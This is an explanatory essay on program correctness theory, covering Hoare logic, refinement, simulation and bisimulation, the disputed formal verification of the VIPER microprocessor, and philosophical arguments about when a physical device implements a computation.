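# Program correctness theory and the verification of physical, learned and self-improving machines

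## How a program is shown to meet its specification

Program correctness theory is the study of what it means for a program to do what it should, and of how to prove that it does. It treats the program as a mathematical object and compares it with a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must do. A proof applies to every input the specification covers, whereas testing shows only how the program behaved on the inputs somebody tried. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces the subject to three articles, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969. Researchers have since applied the same ideas to operating systems and microprocessors, and later to neural networks and programs that rewrite their own code. The less a system resembles an ordinary program, the harder it is to say what the specification is and which object the proof is about.

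### Triples and weakest preconditions

A program works on variables, which one can picture as labelled boxes holding numbers. The contents of all the boxes at one moment make up the program's *state*. The basic instruction is assignment: `x := x + 1` works out the value on the right and puts it in the box on the left. Hoare's 1969 paper, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, proposed to describe a program by what one can assert about the state before and after it runs. In today's notation a Hoare triple looks like this:

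```
{P} C {Q}
```

In the Hoare triple {P} C {Q}, P is the precondition, C is the program and Q is the postcondition. The triple means that if P holds when C starts, and C finishes, then Q holds when C finishes.

Take a program that swaps the contents of two boxes without using a third:

```
x := x + y
y := x − y
x := x − y
```

Call the starting values a and b. The precondition is "x = a and y = b", and the postcondition is "x = b and y = a". Hoare's rule for assignment works backwards: if a statement about x is to hold after `x := f`, then the same statement with f written in place of x must hold before it. The proof starts from the wanted result and climbs:

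```
wanted at the end       x = b  and  y = a
before  x := x − y      x − y = b  and  y = a
before  y := x − y      x − (x − y) = b  and  x − y = a
     which simplifies to     y = b  and  x − y = a
before  x := x + y      y = b  and  (x + y) − y = a
     which simplifies to     y = b  and  x = a
```

The last line is the precondition. The composition rule joins the steps. If one instruction leads from P to R and the next leads from R to Q, the pair leads from P to Q. The program therefore swaps any two numbers.

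The program swaps any two numbers for which (x + y) − y equals x. A computer's integers have a largest value, and Hoare listed three things a machine might do with a sum that exceeds it: never complete the operation, stick at the maximum, or wrap round past zero. His example machine has only the numbers 0 to 3. Suppose the swap starts with x = 2 and y = 3. If the arithmetic wraps, 2 + 3 gives 1, and the remaining lines correctly produce x = 3 and y = 2. If it sticks, 2 + 3 gives 3, the next line sets y to 0, and the 2 is lost. The program and the proof are the same in both cases, but the proof relies on a law of arithmetic that doesn't hold on the sticking machine. Hoare proposed listing any such machine-dependent law among the preconditions. A proof's *trusted base* is whatever it assumes to be correct without proving it, such as the arithmetic, the hardware or the software that checks the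 proof.

On the machine that never completes an oversized sum, the triple is true, for a poor reason. The program never finishes, so a promise about what will hold at the finish costs nothing. Hoare said openly that his rules gave no way to prove that a program terminates, and his own worked example has the same gap. It divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r:

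```
r := x;  q := 0
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;  q := 1 + q
```

The proof rests on an *invariant*, a statement that is true when the loop begins and remains true after each pass. The invariant here is x = r + y × q. It holds at the start because r is x and q is 0, and each pass preserves it by subtracting y from r and adding 1 to q. The loop stops only when r is smaller than y, so at the end q and r are the quotient and remainder. Hoare's twelve-line proof has no precondition, so the theorem also covers division by zero. The triple still holds when y = 0, even though the loop subtracts zero forever.

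Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, tightened the definition. The *weakest precondition* wp(C, Q) is the condition satisfied by exactly those starting states from which C is certain to finish, and to finish with Q true. For an assignment `x := f` it is Q with f in place of x. For two instructions in a row,

```
wp(C1; C2, Q) = wp(C1, wp(C2, Q))
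```

so the hand proof of the swap was a computation of a weakest precondition, line by line. To show that a program meets its specification, termination included, one shows that P implies wp(C, Q). Loops need one thing more than an invariant: a whole number that drops by at least one on every pass and cannot go below zero. In the division program r is such a number, but only if y is greater than zero, and "y > 0" is accordingly the weakest precondition that Hoare's version lacked. Substitution is routine. Finding the invariant and the shrinking number is not, and Dijkstra regarded that as the part of programming that still takes invention.

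### Refinement

Dijkstra's paper also contains a program that finds the position of the largest value in a list. If several values tie for largest, the program may return the position of any of them. Dijkstra admitted that he had to overcome considerable mental resistance before he could take such programs seriously, because on the hardware he knew, behaviour that nobody could reproduce usually meant a fault. But a specification must leave some details open to give the implementer any freedom.

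Suppose a specification requires a program to return any one position of a given key in a list, provided the key is there. For the list 7, 3, 9, 3 and the key 3, it allows the answers 2 and 4. A program that scans from the left returns 2. If a behaviour is an input together with a possible output, the specification allows two behaviours for this input, and the program has one of them. The program is a *refinement* of the specification, which means that every behaviour of the concrete system (the program) is one that the abstract description (the specification) allows.

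```
behaviours(program) ⊆ behaviours(specification)
```

A program that scans from the right refines the same specification, and so does one that chooses randomly between the two positions. Each is an *implementation* of the specification, and the refinement relation does not rank them. If the key is missing, the specification allows any behavior.

The definition of refinement must also require the program to return an answer for every input the specification covers. By inclusion alone, a program that never returns an answer would refine every specification, because its set of behaviours is empty and the empty set is a subset of every set.

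Refinement is transitive because inclusion is. If every behaviour of the machine code is also a behaviour of the source program, and the specification allows every behaviour of the source program, then the specification allows every behaviour of the machine code. This makes large proofs possible because the work can be divided. One team can prove that the source program refines the specification and another that the machine code refines the source program, so nobody has to compare millions of machine instructions directly with the requirements. The best-known proof structured this way is the verification of seL4, an operating system kernel.

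### Changing the data

A refinement step often changes what the program stores as well as what it does. A specification may speak of a set of numbers, in which order and repetition mean nothing, while the program keeps a list, in which both exist. Hoare (1972), in *Proof of correctness of data representations*, gave the standard treatment. One writes down an *abstraction function*, the map from concrete states to the abstract states they represent. For lists standing for sets it is simply

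```
α(L) = the set of elements that occur in L
```

The lists ⟨3, 1⟩, ⟨1, 3⟩ and ⟨3, 1, 3⟩ all represent the set {1, 3}. One then checks each operation by going round a square: operating on the list and then applying α must give the same set as applying α and then operating on the set. Let insertion put the new element x at the front of the list. The elements of the longer list are x and whatever was in L already, so

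```
α(x followed by L) = {x} ∪ α(L)
```

and the right-hand side is what inserting x into a set means. The operation is correct, and the check never mentioned the rest of the program.

Duplicates in the list can make deletion incorrect. If the program removes only the first 3 from ⟨3, 1, 3⟩, the list ⟨1, 3⟩ remains, which represents {1, 3}, whereas deleting 3 from the set should leave {1}. The programmer can fix this by making deletion remove every copy. Alternatively, the program can maintain an invariant that no element occurs twice, but then insertion must check whether an element is already present before adding it. Inserting without this check and deleting only the first copy each look reasonable alone, but the abstraction function shows that they conflict.

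Present-day libraries work the same way. In the hashed sets that AdaCore supplies for the SPARK programming language, a function called Model exists only for proof and returns the mathematical set that the data structure represents. That set differs so much from the actual memory layout that AdaCore put two intermediate layers between them. Each layer is a data refinement of the one above it, and because refinement is transitive, the memory layout refines the mathematical set.

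### Simulation

Many systems, such as operating systems and lift controllers, are meant to keep running, so they have no final answer to inspect. Their correctness depends on the order of events. Refinement for these systems is defined using *traces*, which are possible sequences of observable events or states. The concrete system refines the abstract one if each of its traces is also a trace of the abstract one. But no one can check every trace individually, because a system may have infinitely many, some of them infinitely long.

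*Simulation* avoids this by matching single steps. The essay *Specification Refinement* describes it as a game: after each move of the detailed system, one tries to make an equivalent move in the abstract system. In its example, two processes each increase a counter by one. The abstract design does this in a single indivisible step. In the detailed design, a process reads the counter into a private variable and, in a later step, writes back that value plus one. Reading doesn't change the abstract counter, so the abstract system stays in the same state. If both processes read 0 before either writes, they will both write 1. The first write matches an abstract step from 0 to 1, but the second has no equivalent move, because the abstract counter can only go to 2. A model checker, a program that exhaustively explores a system's possible states, found this sequence of steps. Adding a lock that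 prevents one process from reading while the other is between reading and writing fixed the design.

Lynch and Vaandrager (1995), in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, give the condition in general form. Let A be the concrete system and B the abstract one, and write s —a→ s′ when a system can go from state s to state s′ by the action a. A *forward simulation* is a relation R between states of A and states of B such that:

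```
start:  for every start state s of A there is a start state u of B
        with  s R u
step:   if  s R u  and  s —a→ s′  in A,  there is a u′
        with  u =a⇒ u′  in B  and  s′ R u′
```

The double arrow lets B take several steps, or none, as long as the events visible from outside are the same. An abstraction function is the special case in which R relates each concrete state to exactly one abstract state.

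The conditions on start states and single steps imply trace inclusion for all executions, including infinite ones. Any execution of A passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The start condition guarantees that B has a start state u₀ related to s₀. The step condition then guarantees that B can reach a state u₁, related to s₁, from u₀ with the same visible action. Because s₁ and u₁ are related, the step condition applies again, and repeating it gives an execution of B with the same trace.

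*Specification Refinement* states that if the abstract system never does a certain bad thing, or is bound to do a certain good thing, the same is true of the concrete system. The concrete system does not inherit possibilities or secrecy. For example, the left-to-right search will never return 4, although its specification allows it. To see how secrecy can be lost, suppose the search program picks between positions 2 and 4 according to one digit of a password. The specification permits both answers, so the program is a valid refinement, but it leaks the digit. Secrecy is a *hyperproperty*, a property of a system's whole set of traces that no single trace can show, so refinement can destroy it by removing some of the traces.

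Simulation guarantees trace inclusion, but the converse holds only in part. Lynch and Vaandrager show that if every trace of A is also a trace of B, and B is deterministic (roughly, the events so far fix its state), then there is a forward simulation from A to B. If B is not deterministic, there may be no forward simulation. Every case of inclusion between finite traces can still be proved by using a suitable intermediate system to combine a forward simulation with a *backward simulation*. A backward simulation matches each step starting from its end state.

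### Two drinks machines

The standard example of equal traces without simulation is a pair of drinks machines, which Sangiorgi (2012), in *An Introduction to Bisimulation and Coinduction*, uses to introduce his subject. In the open machine a coin unlocks both buttons, and the customer presses tea or coffee. In the locking machine the coin trips a mechanism that leaves only one button working, sometimes tea and sometimes coffee. Leaving out the collecting of the cup:

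```
open:      idle —coin→ paid      paid —tea→ idle      paid —coffee→ idle
locking:   idle —coin→ T         T —tea→ idle
           idle —coin→ K         K —coffee→ idle
```

Both machines produce the same traces: a coin, then tea or coffee, then another coin, and so on. They are *trace equivalent*, so an engineer could not tell which machine produced a given sales log. But a customer who has paid and wants coffee can tell the machines apart if only the tea button responds.

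*Bisimulation* is the relation that captures the customer's point of view. It matches the states of two systems so that each can copy every move of the other. In symbols, whenever P R Q:

```
if  P —a→ P′,  there is a Q′ with  Q —a→ Q′  and  P′ R Q′
if  Q —a→ Q′,  there is a P′ with  P —a→ P′  and  P′ R Q′
```

No bisimulation relates the two machines. When the locking machine takes a coin and moves to T, the open machine can match that only by moving to its paid state, so a bisimulation would have to relate T to the paid state. But the paid state allows coffee and T does not. The open machine does simulate the locking machine, since it can match every move the locking machine makes. The locking machine does not simulate the open machine, because the paid state offers both drinks and neither T nor K does.

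Trace equivalence is enough for someone who only reads the record, but it is too coarse for anything that interacts with the system as it runs. For deterministic systems, trace equivalence and bisimilarity coincide, by a theorem of David Park's given in lecture notes from RWTH Aachen's *Concurrency Theory* (2015). The theorem doesn't apply to the locking machine, which is not deterministic because the same coin can lead to two different states.

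Bisimilar systems can have different internal structures. In one of Sangiorgi's examples, a device with two states and a device with three both alternate between the actions a and b, and they are bisimilar. Whether two systems are bisimilar also depends on which events are visible in the model. Sangiorgi remarks that the colour of the drinks machine is irrelevant, and the model also omits its heat, its power use and how long it takes to pour.

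He gives a sharper example from programming. `X := 2` and `X := 1; X := X + 1` leave the same value in X, so they are equal as functions from starting state to final state. But if each runs in parallel with another program that also performs `X := 2`, the single assignment always ends with 2, while the pair can end with 3 if the other program's assignment falls between its two steps. A program's intermediate steps can therefore affect the result when another program can change the same memory.

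### Schools, and a recent reconstruction

These ideas come from several overlapping schools. Hoare's school gave programming languages axioms and rules of proof, and Dijkstra's turned the rules into a calculation that works backward from the postcondition to the start of the program. Robin Milner defined simulation between programs in a 1971 report, which Hoare's paper on data representation cites. Milner later built a theory of interacting processes, in which bisimulation, usually credited to Park, became the central notion of equality. Ralph-Johan Back and Carroll Morgan developed the refinement calculus, which rewrites a specification by correctness-preserving laws until only executable code is left. Hoare and He Jifeng worked on data refinement, including counterparts of forward and backward simulation, and on a common framework in which programs and specifications are objects of the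 same kind.

Meyer and Weber (2025), in *Meanings as programs*, rebuild much of this from elementary set theory. They define a program or specification as a relation that links starting states to their possible results, plus a set of states from which it may start. A choice between programs is a union, and running one after another is composition of relations. They prove as theorems the laws that Hoare and his colleagues had postulated as axioms, and they checked the theorems in Isabelle/HOL, a *proof assistant*, which is a program that checks each step of the proofs people write in it.

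Meyer and Weber sharply criticize the older method because nobody knows whether a set of postulated laws is consistent. They cite Shaoying Liu's finding that Morgan's laws let one refine an operation that can be carried out into one that cannot. They therefore reserve "implementation" for a refinement that produces a result wherever it must. They also distinguish refinement from specialization, two ideas that are often conflated in the literature. A refinement in their sense may accept inputs that the original ruled out. When the new program merely has fewer behaviours, they call it a specialization, and only specialization is always safe when one replaces a part of a larger program.

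Still, a single model does not allow for different implementations in the way Hoare wanted axioms to. In his 2009 *Retrospective*, he recalled wanting axioms strong enough for programmers to prove their programs correct and weak enough to permit a variety of implementations on very different hardware. The three kinds of overflow are an example of that variety. Meyer and Weber also restrict their definition to programs that turn an input into an output and leave continuously running systems for later, so Milner's line of work is still the one to use for something like a drinks machine.

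### From intention to execution

A description is a specification only in relation to another description. Meyer and Weber observe that an assignment is an implementation to the application programmer but a specification to the author of the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* follows the philosopher Giuseppe Primiero in arranging these descriptions in six levels, each of which sets the standard of correctness for the one below. Its example is a telephone app that filters out call centres, which the lower rows of the table here fill in.

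| Level | In the call filter | How one checks it against the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | "Stop these people ringing me" | Nothing stands above it |
| Specification | Keep a blacklist, update it every few days, refuse calls from numbers on it | By asking the customer |
| Algorithm | A method for searching the list | By proof |
| Source code | The method written in a language such as Java | By proof |
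| Machine code | Instructions for the phone's processor | By proof |
| Execution | Electrical events in the phone | By test |

Each level can be implemented in many ways at the level below. Many algorithms can search a list, and chips with different designs can run the same machine code if they share an *instruction set architecture*, the published description of what each instruction does but not how the chip does it.

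The philosopher Raymond Turner, whose account the encyclopedia follows here, says that a description becomes a specification when somebody gives it "correctness jurisdiction" over an artefact. A specification and a scientific model can contain the same sentences and differ only in what counts as wrong when there is a mismatch. If a phone doesn't match its specification, the phone is wrong, whereas a mismatch between a weather model and the weather is an error in the model. Turner grants that treating the specification as always right is an idealisation, because engineers do revise specifications that prove too expensive, physically impossible or untrue to what the customer wanted.

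That third reason marks a limit on everything above. Dijkstra specified the larger of two numbers x and y as a value m for which

```
(m = x or m = y)  and  m ≥ x  and  m ≥ y
```

Without the bracket, the specification still looks plausible, since the maximum is at least as large as both numbers. But for non-negative numbers the program `m := x + y` now meets it too, and this can be shown with a short, valid proof. The call filter can go wrong in the same way. It can do exactly what its specification requires and still let through a call centre with a new number while blocking a hospital that has inherited an old one. No proof of the lower levels can detect this, because each of them takes the specification as its standard. According to the encyclopedia, proving the specification itself correct would require access to the mental states of the people who asked for the system. Hoare had made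 the same point in 1969 when he wrote that his methods apply *if* one can describe the user's intentions rigorously.

The series ends in a physical object. Hoare expected proofs to extend downwards from the program to its compiler and then to the computer's circuits, after which one could predict results with "a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics". The axioms for those circuits belong to a *formal model*, a mathematical object that describes the physical circuits and is the subject of the proof. Refinement relates one mathematical object to another, so it can reach the model of the chip but not the chip itself. Engineers use tests or measurements to judge the chip's *conformance*, the agreement between its observed behaviour and the model. Whether anyone may then call the device itself proved correct became openly disputed.

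## The VIPER microprocessor and proof about physical devices

In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British defence laboratory at Malvern, tried to prove a commercially available chip correct down to its circuits. The chip was called VIPER, the Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability. The motive, according to *The VIPER Microprocessor* (Kershaw, 1987), was that computer control could in principle prevent many accidents in aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, but nobody could yet trust computers with people's lives.

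The designers kept VIPER simple so that they could reason about it. It has a handful of registers (storage cells inside the processor) and no interrupts (signals that make a processor drop its current task) in the usual sense. It halts if it meets an illegal instruction or an unexpected overflow, or if memory fails to respond in time. RSRE hired Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge to do some of the proofs. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn later quoted promotional material that offered buyers "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it".

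### Four descriptions of one chip

NASA hired a Texas company, Computational Logic, to review that claim. In *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) found four descriptions of the chip, each more detailed than the one before, with a different kind of argument connecting each description to the next.

| Level | What it describes | Argument connecting it to a higher level |
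|---|---|---|
| Top | The change each instruction makes to the memory and the visible registers | None needed |
| Major state | The phases of an instruction, such as fetching it or reading memory | Cohn's complete, machine-checked proof against the top level |
| Block | Units such as the decoder and the arithmetic unit, with the data that passes between them | Cohn's unfinished proof against the top level |
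| Gate | The circuit for the manufacturers to build | RSRE's incomplete simulation against the block level |

The top level is the specification, a single function called NEXT. It takes the memory, the program counter, three registers and two flags, and returns their values after one instruction.

Cohn worked in HOL, a proof assistant that Mike Gordon had built at Cambridge. Cohn (1987), in *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor*, reported the first result, which connects the top two levels. Let `run` carry the major-state machine through all the phases of one instruction, and let `visible` discard the internal registers that a programmer can't see. In this notation she proved, for every type of instruction, that

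```
visible(run(s)) = NEXT(visible(s))
```

This is the square that Hoare drew for data representations, with `visible` as the abstraction function. The proof took six months and more than a million elementary inferences. John Cullyer of RSRE had already written a proof of the same correspondence by hand, but Cohn discovered that the major-state description was wrong, so Cullyer's proof could not have been right. In one place, when checking for illegal instructions, the processor looked at the previous instruction, which was still in the register, instead of the one it had just fetched.

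The theorem covers little of what a processor does. Both levels use the same formal expression for the arithmetic unit, and the proof never evaluates it. If the expression had described a unit that added incorrectly, the same proof would still have succeeded. Cohn wrote that nobody could usefully call VIPER verified on that basis.

The block level does describe arithmetic. RSRE supplied it partly as formulas and partly as a drawing of how the units connect, so Cohn had to combine them into one formal description, guessing some connections from the names of the lines. She swapped two line names in her first attempt. HOL then derived plausible-looking results from the faulty description, and she found the mistake only later, by unsystematic inspection.

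With the description repaired, she derived the effect of every instruction on the block-level registers. She did not complete the last step, which was to prove that these effects match NEXT. The formulas for addition give an idea of what was missing:

```
top level:     the low 32 bits of  a′ + b′
block level:   the low 32 bits of  a + b
```

Here a′ and b′ are 33-bit copies of the 32-bit words a and b, made by repeating the leading bit. Repeating it adds either 0 or 2³² to the number. The low 32 bits of a sum are its remainder on division by 2³², so adding 2³² doesn't change them and the two results agree. A person can see this in a minute, but HOL had no library of theorems about bit strings from which to derive it, and for other operations the agreement was much less clear. Money was also short, so Cohn gave her formulas to the designers, who looked them over and saw no obvious errors.

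Even a finished proof would not have shown that VIPER can add integers. NEXT defines addition as an operation on 32-bit words, and Brock and Hunt point out that RSRE never supplied an abstraction function from those words to positive and negative numbers. RSRE also did not define when a result is too large to represent, so there was no definition against which to check the overflow flag. A programmer who wanted to prove that a VIPER program computes a + b therefore had no specification of integer addition to use in the proof.

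RSRE checked the gate-level description against the block-level one with a method called intelligent exhaustion. It simulates both descriptions on the same inputs and compares the outputs, but marks some inputs as "unknown" to save work. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so one simulation with the other input unknown covers two cases. If the input patterns together cover every case, the method amounts to a proof. RSRE ran more than 6,000 patterns and found design errors that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed, but nobody proved that the patterns covered every case.

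The shortcut does not work for adders, because every input can affect the carry. The number of patterns needed for the carry output of an n-bit adder grows as 2ⁿ⁺², which for 32 bits is about 17 billion. RSRE therefore checked the arithmetic unit in slices of four bits and argued informally that the whole unit was correct if all eight slices were. In August 1989 it rechecked a later version of the chip with a better technique and confirmed everything except some comparators that were too large to analyse.

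Brock and Hunt concluded that RSRE had verified VIPER in the traditional engineering sense, by simulation and informal checks, but not formally. They compared it with the FM8502, a processor from their own company, so they had an interest in the result. Still, the comparison shows that some of the gaps were avoidable. The FM8502 proofs used one logic from the gates up to a programming language, and they covered resets and slow memory, which NEXT leaves out.

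### Cohn's warning and the lawsuit

Cohn's note is mostly about the word "verified". A proof relates a description of what the designers intended to a description of the chip, and it can't establish that either description is accurate.

She had evidence that this mattered in practice. None of the errors she found in the top two levels appeared in the manufactured chips. The chips were already in production when her work began, and the manufacturers seem to have worked from different design documents. Even a flawless proof about the descriptions she studied would therefore have established little about the chips themselves.

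Cohn's theorems also assume normal operation, meaning that during each instruction nobody resets the machine and the timer that guards against a dead memory never runs out. The safety features exist partly to handle these events. A design could satisfy every theorem and still reset wrongly. Cohn asked that anyone who calls a system verified state which behaviours the specification covers, how detailed the lowest description is, and what the proof assumes about operating conditions.

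She also guessed, while disclaiming expertise, that the correctness of the abstract design contributes rather little to the reliability of a whole system. A later count supports her guess, at least for the accidents of that period. In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie collected about 1,100 computer-related accidental deaths up to the end of 1992. He attributed 30 to software errors, 48 to physical causes such as radio interference, and nearly all the rest to the way people and computers interacted. The figures are uncertain, as he acknowledges, partly because a software error leaves no broken part for investigators to find.

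In April 1988 a minister told Parliament that he expected VIPER to be used in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s, according to Hansard (1988). Cohn's critical report reached RSRE the next month. Charter Technologies, a Worcester firm licensed to exploit VIPER commercially, maintained that it did not see her findings until mid-1989. That claim comes from a *Computer Weekly* article that Windley (1990), in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, forwarded to a mailing list for HOL users. The article also reported that Teknis, an Australian company building a railway signalling system around the chip, was threatening legal action.

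Charter acted first, issuing a writ against the Ministry of Defence in January 1991 for negligent misrepresentation. It alleged that nobody had proved the design and that Charter had wasted money and time as a result. The ministry denied this and required Charter to put up £75,000 as security for the ministry's legal costs. RISKS Digest (1991), an online forum on computer hazards, reprinted a report from *The Independent* that Charter had ceased trading on 2 May and dropped the action, and was to enter voluntary liquidation on 4 June. Charter's managing director blamed the company's losses on VIPER and the ministry's refusal to renew other contracts.

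So no court ever ruled on what a seller promises by using the word "proof". That May, a minister told Parliament that theoreticians disagreed about whether VIPER was "proved" in a formal mathematical sense, that nobody had found an error in the design, and that it remained the best processor available for safety-critical work (Hansard, 1991). He added that no safety-critical system under the ministry's control used it.

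### Whether programs and chips can be proved correct

The minister was right that theoreticians disagreed. MacKenzie (1996), in *Proof and the computer*, distinguishes proof as logicians understand it, a formal derivation in which every step follows an explicit rule, from what mathematicians usually mean, a rigorous argument that convinces other competent people. RSRE's combination of hand proof, simulation and inspection was arguably a rigorous argument, but Cohn and her NASA readers were asking for a formal derivation.

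Hoare opened his 1969 paper by calling programming an exact science. He argued that one can, in principle, work out every consequence of running a program from its text "by means of purely deductive reasoning".

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected in the late 1970s that this misdescribes mathematics. They argued that a published proof is only a candidate, and that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, lecture on it, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, which tends to expose mistakes. In one of their examples, an American and a Japanese group proved contradictory results in topology and exchanged proofs, and neither could find the other's error. Program proofs, they said, don't get this scrutiny because they are too long and dull for anyone to want to read. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program to an automatic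 verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED", and they saw no reason for this to convince anyone.

VIPER offers some evidence on both sides. Cullyer's hand proof was the sort that people can read, and it was wrong. The error came to light when Cohn had to produce a machine-checked proof. HOL follows a design by Robin Milner in which only a small core of the software, containing the elementary rules of inference, can create a theorem. The programs that search for a proof may run to dozens of pages and contain mistakes, but those mistakes can't produce a false theorem as long as the core is right. They can only make the search fail. People therefore need to survey only the core, not the million steps. Cohn also describes a safeguard proposed by Keith Hanna, in which laboratories could agree on a format for finished proofs so that a separately written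 checker at another site could go through every step.

Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, argues that it is reasonable to ask people to trust some software, because present-day mathematics already requires trust in tens of thousands of pages of other people's work. That seems right for the inferences, but it doesn't cover whether the theorem is about what it is supposed to be about, which a reader of a proof also checks. HOL checked every step from Cohn's interchanged line names without detecting the mistake, and a person noticed it. Small checkers address the complaint that nobody can survey a long derivation, but somebody still has to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem.

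The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in 1988, and no proof checker can answer it. He distinguished a program as an abstract object from a program as a cause of events in a machine. Suppose an axiom states that `x := x + 1` increases x by one. For an abstract machine the axiom is true by definition, so theorems that rest on it are certain, but they concern nothing physical. For a real machine it is a generalisation from experience. One can lay out the reasoning about a particular chip like this:

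```
1. Any machine that obeys the model M runs program C correctly.    proved
2. This chip obeys M.                                              supported by tests
3. So this chip runs C correctly.                                  no surer than 2
```

A deductive proof makes its conclusion certain only if its premises are certain. Fetzer concluded that program verification cannot, even in theory, guarantee how a program will perform on a physical machine.

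Ten prominent computer scientists signed a letter condemning the journal for publishing Fetzer's article. The replies mainly argued that he had refuted a claim that careful people didn't make. Every application of mathematics goes through a model, and structural engineers still rely on calculations even though steel can contain hidden cracks. But the promotional material for VIPER had made the claim Fetzer attacked. In a foreword to Brock and Hunt's report, the VIPER project leader, John Kershaw, conceded that "in strictly mathematical terms" nobody was justified in claiming a proof of a physical device.

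Fetzer's logic is sound, but proof keeps most of its value. Line 1 still covers every input to the program. Line 2 doesn't refer to the program, so evidence that a chip conforms to M can be reused for every program proved correct against M. The remaining uncertainty is whether the chip conforms to M, and many users can share the work of testing that.

Engineers can also make M more detailed, and have done so since VIPER. Business Weekly's *lowRISC C.I.C. powers-up influential technology toolbox* describes a proof about CHERIoT-Ibex, Microsoft's open-source processor design with built-in memory protection. Teams from Oxford, Cambridge and the company lowRISC showed that for any stream of instructions the design performs the same memory operations as its formal specification. This is close to the connection VIPER's promoters advertised, but the theorem still covers only the design, from which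 a factory must then make the chip.

### When a device computes

Line 2 of Fetzer's argument needs more explanation than it usually gets. The model M contains zeros and ones but the chip contains voltages, so one must decide which voltages count as which symbols before testing whether the chip conforms to M. Philosophers call the simplest theory of this relation the *simple mapping account*. Let P be a physical system and C an abstract machine with a rule for its next state.

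```
P computes C if there is a map f from physical states of P
to states of C such that
    whenever P goes from p to p′,
    the rule of C takes f(p) to f(p′).
```

The map f is an abstraction function from the states of a physical object, in this case a piece of silicon. In Hoare's version, the programmer defines both the concrete and the abstract states mathematically. The account here puts no limits on how one may describe the silicon's states or choose f.

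An engineer measures the voltages at the two inputs and the output of one electronic gate and records them in the first three columns of this table. The other columns translate the measurements under two labellings.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If high is 0 and low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
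| high | low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If high voltage represents 1, the gate is AND, because its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high voltage represents 0, the same gate is OR, because its output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Electrical engineers use both conventions and call them positive and negative logic, respectively.

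The ambiguity extends to larger circuits. Suppose the designer of a 32-bit adder permanently ties its carry input to low. If high represents 1, the circuit computes a + b. If high represents 0, the carry input is always 1, and the circuit computes a + b + 1. This follows from the usual representation of negative numbers, in which flipping every bit of a gives −a − 1. The circuit adds the flipped words to get −a − b − 2, and flipping that result gives a + b + 1. Measuring the circuit could not settle which of the two sums it computes.

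Hilary Putnam pushed this much further in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, which is an abstract machine with finitely many states. Suppose an automaton without inputs alternates between the states A and B, and consider a rock over four moments. The rock is exposed to light, heat and gravity from outside, so its exact physical state is never twice the same. Call the four states r₁ to r₄ and define the map afterwards:

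```
moment         1     2     3     4
rock           r₁    r₂    r₃    r₄
automaton      A     B     A     B

f(r₁) = f(r₃) = A        f(r₂) = f(r₄) = B
```

Every step the rock took now matches a step of the automaton, as the simple mapping account requires. The construction works for any automaton and any finite run. Putnam granted that inputs and outputs restrict which automata an object can implement, since a rock cannot take typed input. But he concluded that anything with the right inputs and outputs implements every internal design that would produce those outputs from those inputs. On that view, a chip that gives the right answers would implement the correct major-state machine and also any other machine with the same results, however its circuits worked.

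John Searle used a similar example in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He argued that the wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern of their movements has the same structure as WordStar, a word processor. He concluded that computation is not a feature of physics, and that a thing computes only relative to somebody who interprets it.

If every object implements every program, then even a broken chip implements its specification. Replies to Putnam and Searle propose conditions for implementation beyond the existence of a mapping from the object's physical states to the program's states.

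### Replies to the triviality arguments

David Chalmers answered Putnam in 1996 by pointing out that the map for the rock covers only what the rock happened to do. He argued that implementation also concerns what a system would do in other circumstances. The gate would produce a high output if it received two high inputs, even if nobody ever applies them. There is no corresponding fact about the rock, because the map doesn't mention any state the rock might have been in but wasn't.

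Chalmers noticed that this requirement alone is weaker than it looks. Suppose an object contains a reliable clock and a dial with many settings, and each setting stands for a different starting state of an automaton without inputs. We can then map each combination of clock reading and dial setting to the state the automaton would have reached by that time from that start. This map is correct for every possible run, even though the object only keeps time.

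He therefore also required the map to assign each of the many separate bits in a real processor's state to its own part of the device. These parts must affect each other according to the abstract rule. For example, if the next value of a bit in VIPER's accumulator depends on bits in other registers, the circuits for those registers must influence the circuit for that bit. A clock and a dial are not organised this way, and Chalmers thought it very unlikely that a rock or a wall is.

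These conditions resemble the rules for simulation between formal systems, which also require a match for every step a system *could* take. To apply them, a verifier has to make claims about all inputs and look inside the device. They don't determine whether the gate is AND or OR, because both labellings respect every causal relation in the circuit. They also don't include the notion of a fault. If one bit of VIPER's accumulator is stuck at 0, then by Chalmers's conditions the chip perfectly implements a slightly different automaton, in which that bit is always 0.

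A map can also do some of the computing that the device should do. Suppose two wires that never touch are called an AND gate, and the result is read as 1 if both wires are high and as 0 otherwise. The answer is right for every input, although nothing has happened in the wires. Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini rule out such cases in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024) by requiring a *robust mapping*, in which the physical states carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational states do. The two wires carry too much, because when the result is read as 0, their voltages still show which of three pairs of inputs produced it, information that the 0 alone does not carry. Putnam's rock also fails, because each of its states reveals the exact moment in the run, while the computational state A reveals only that B comes next.

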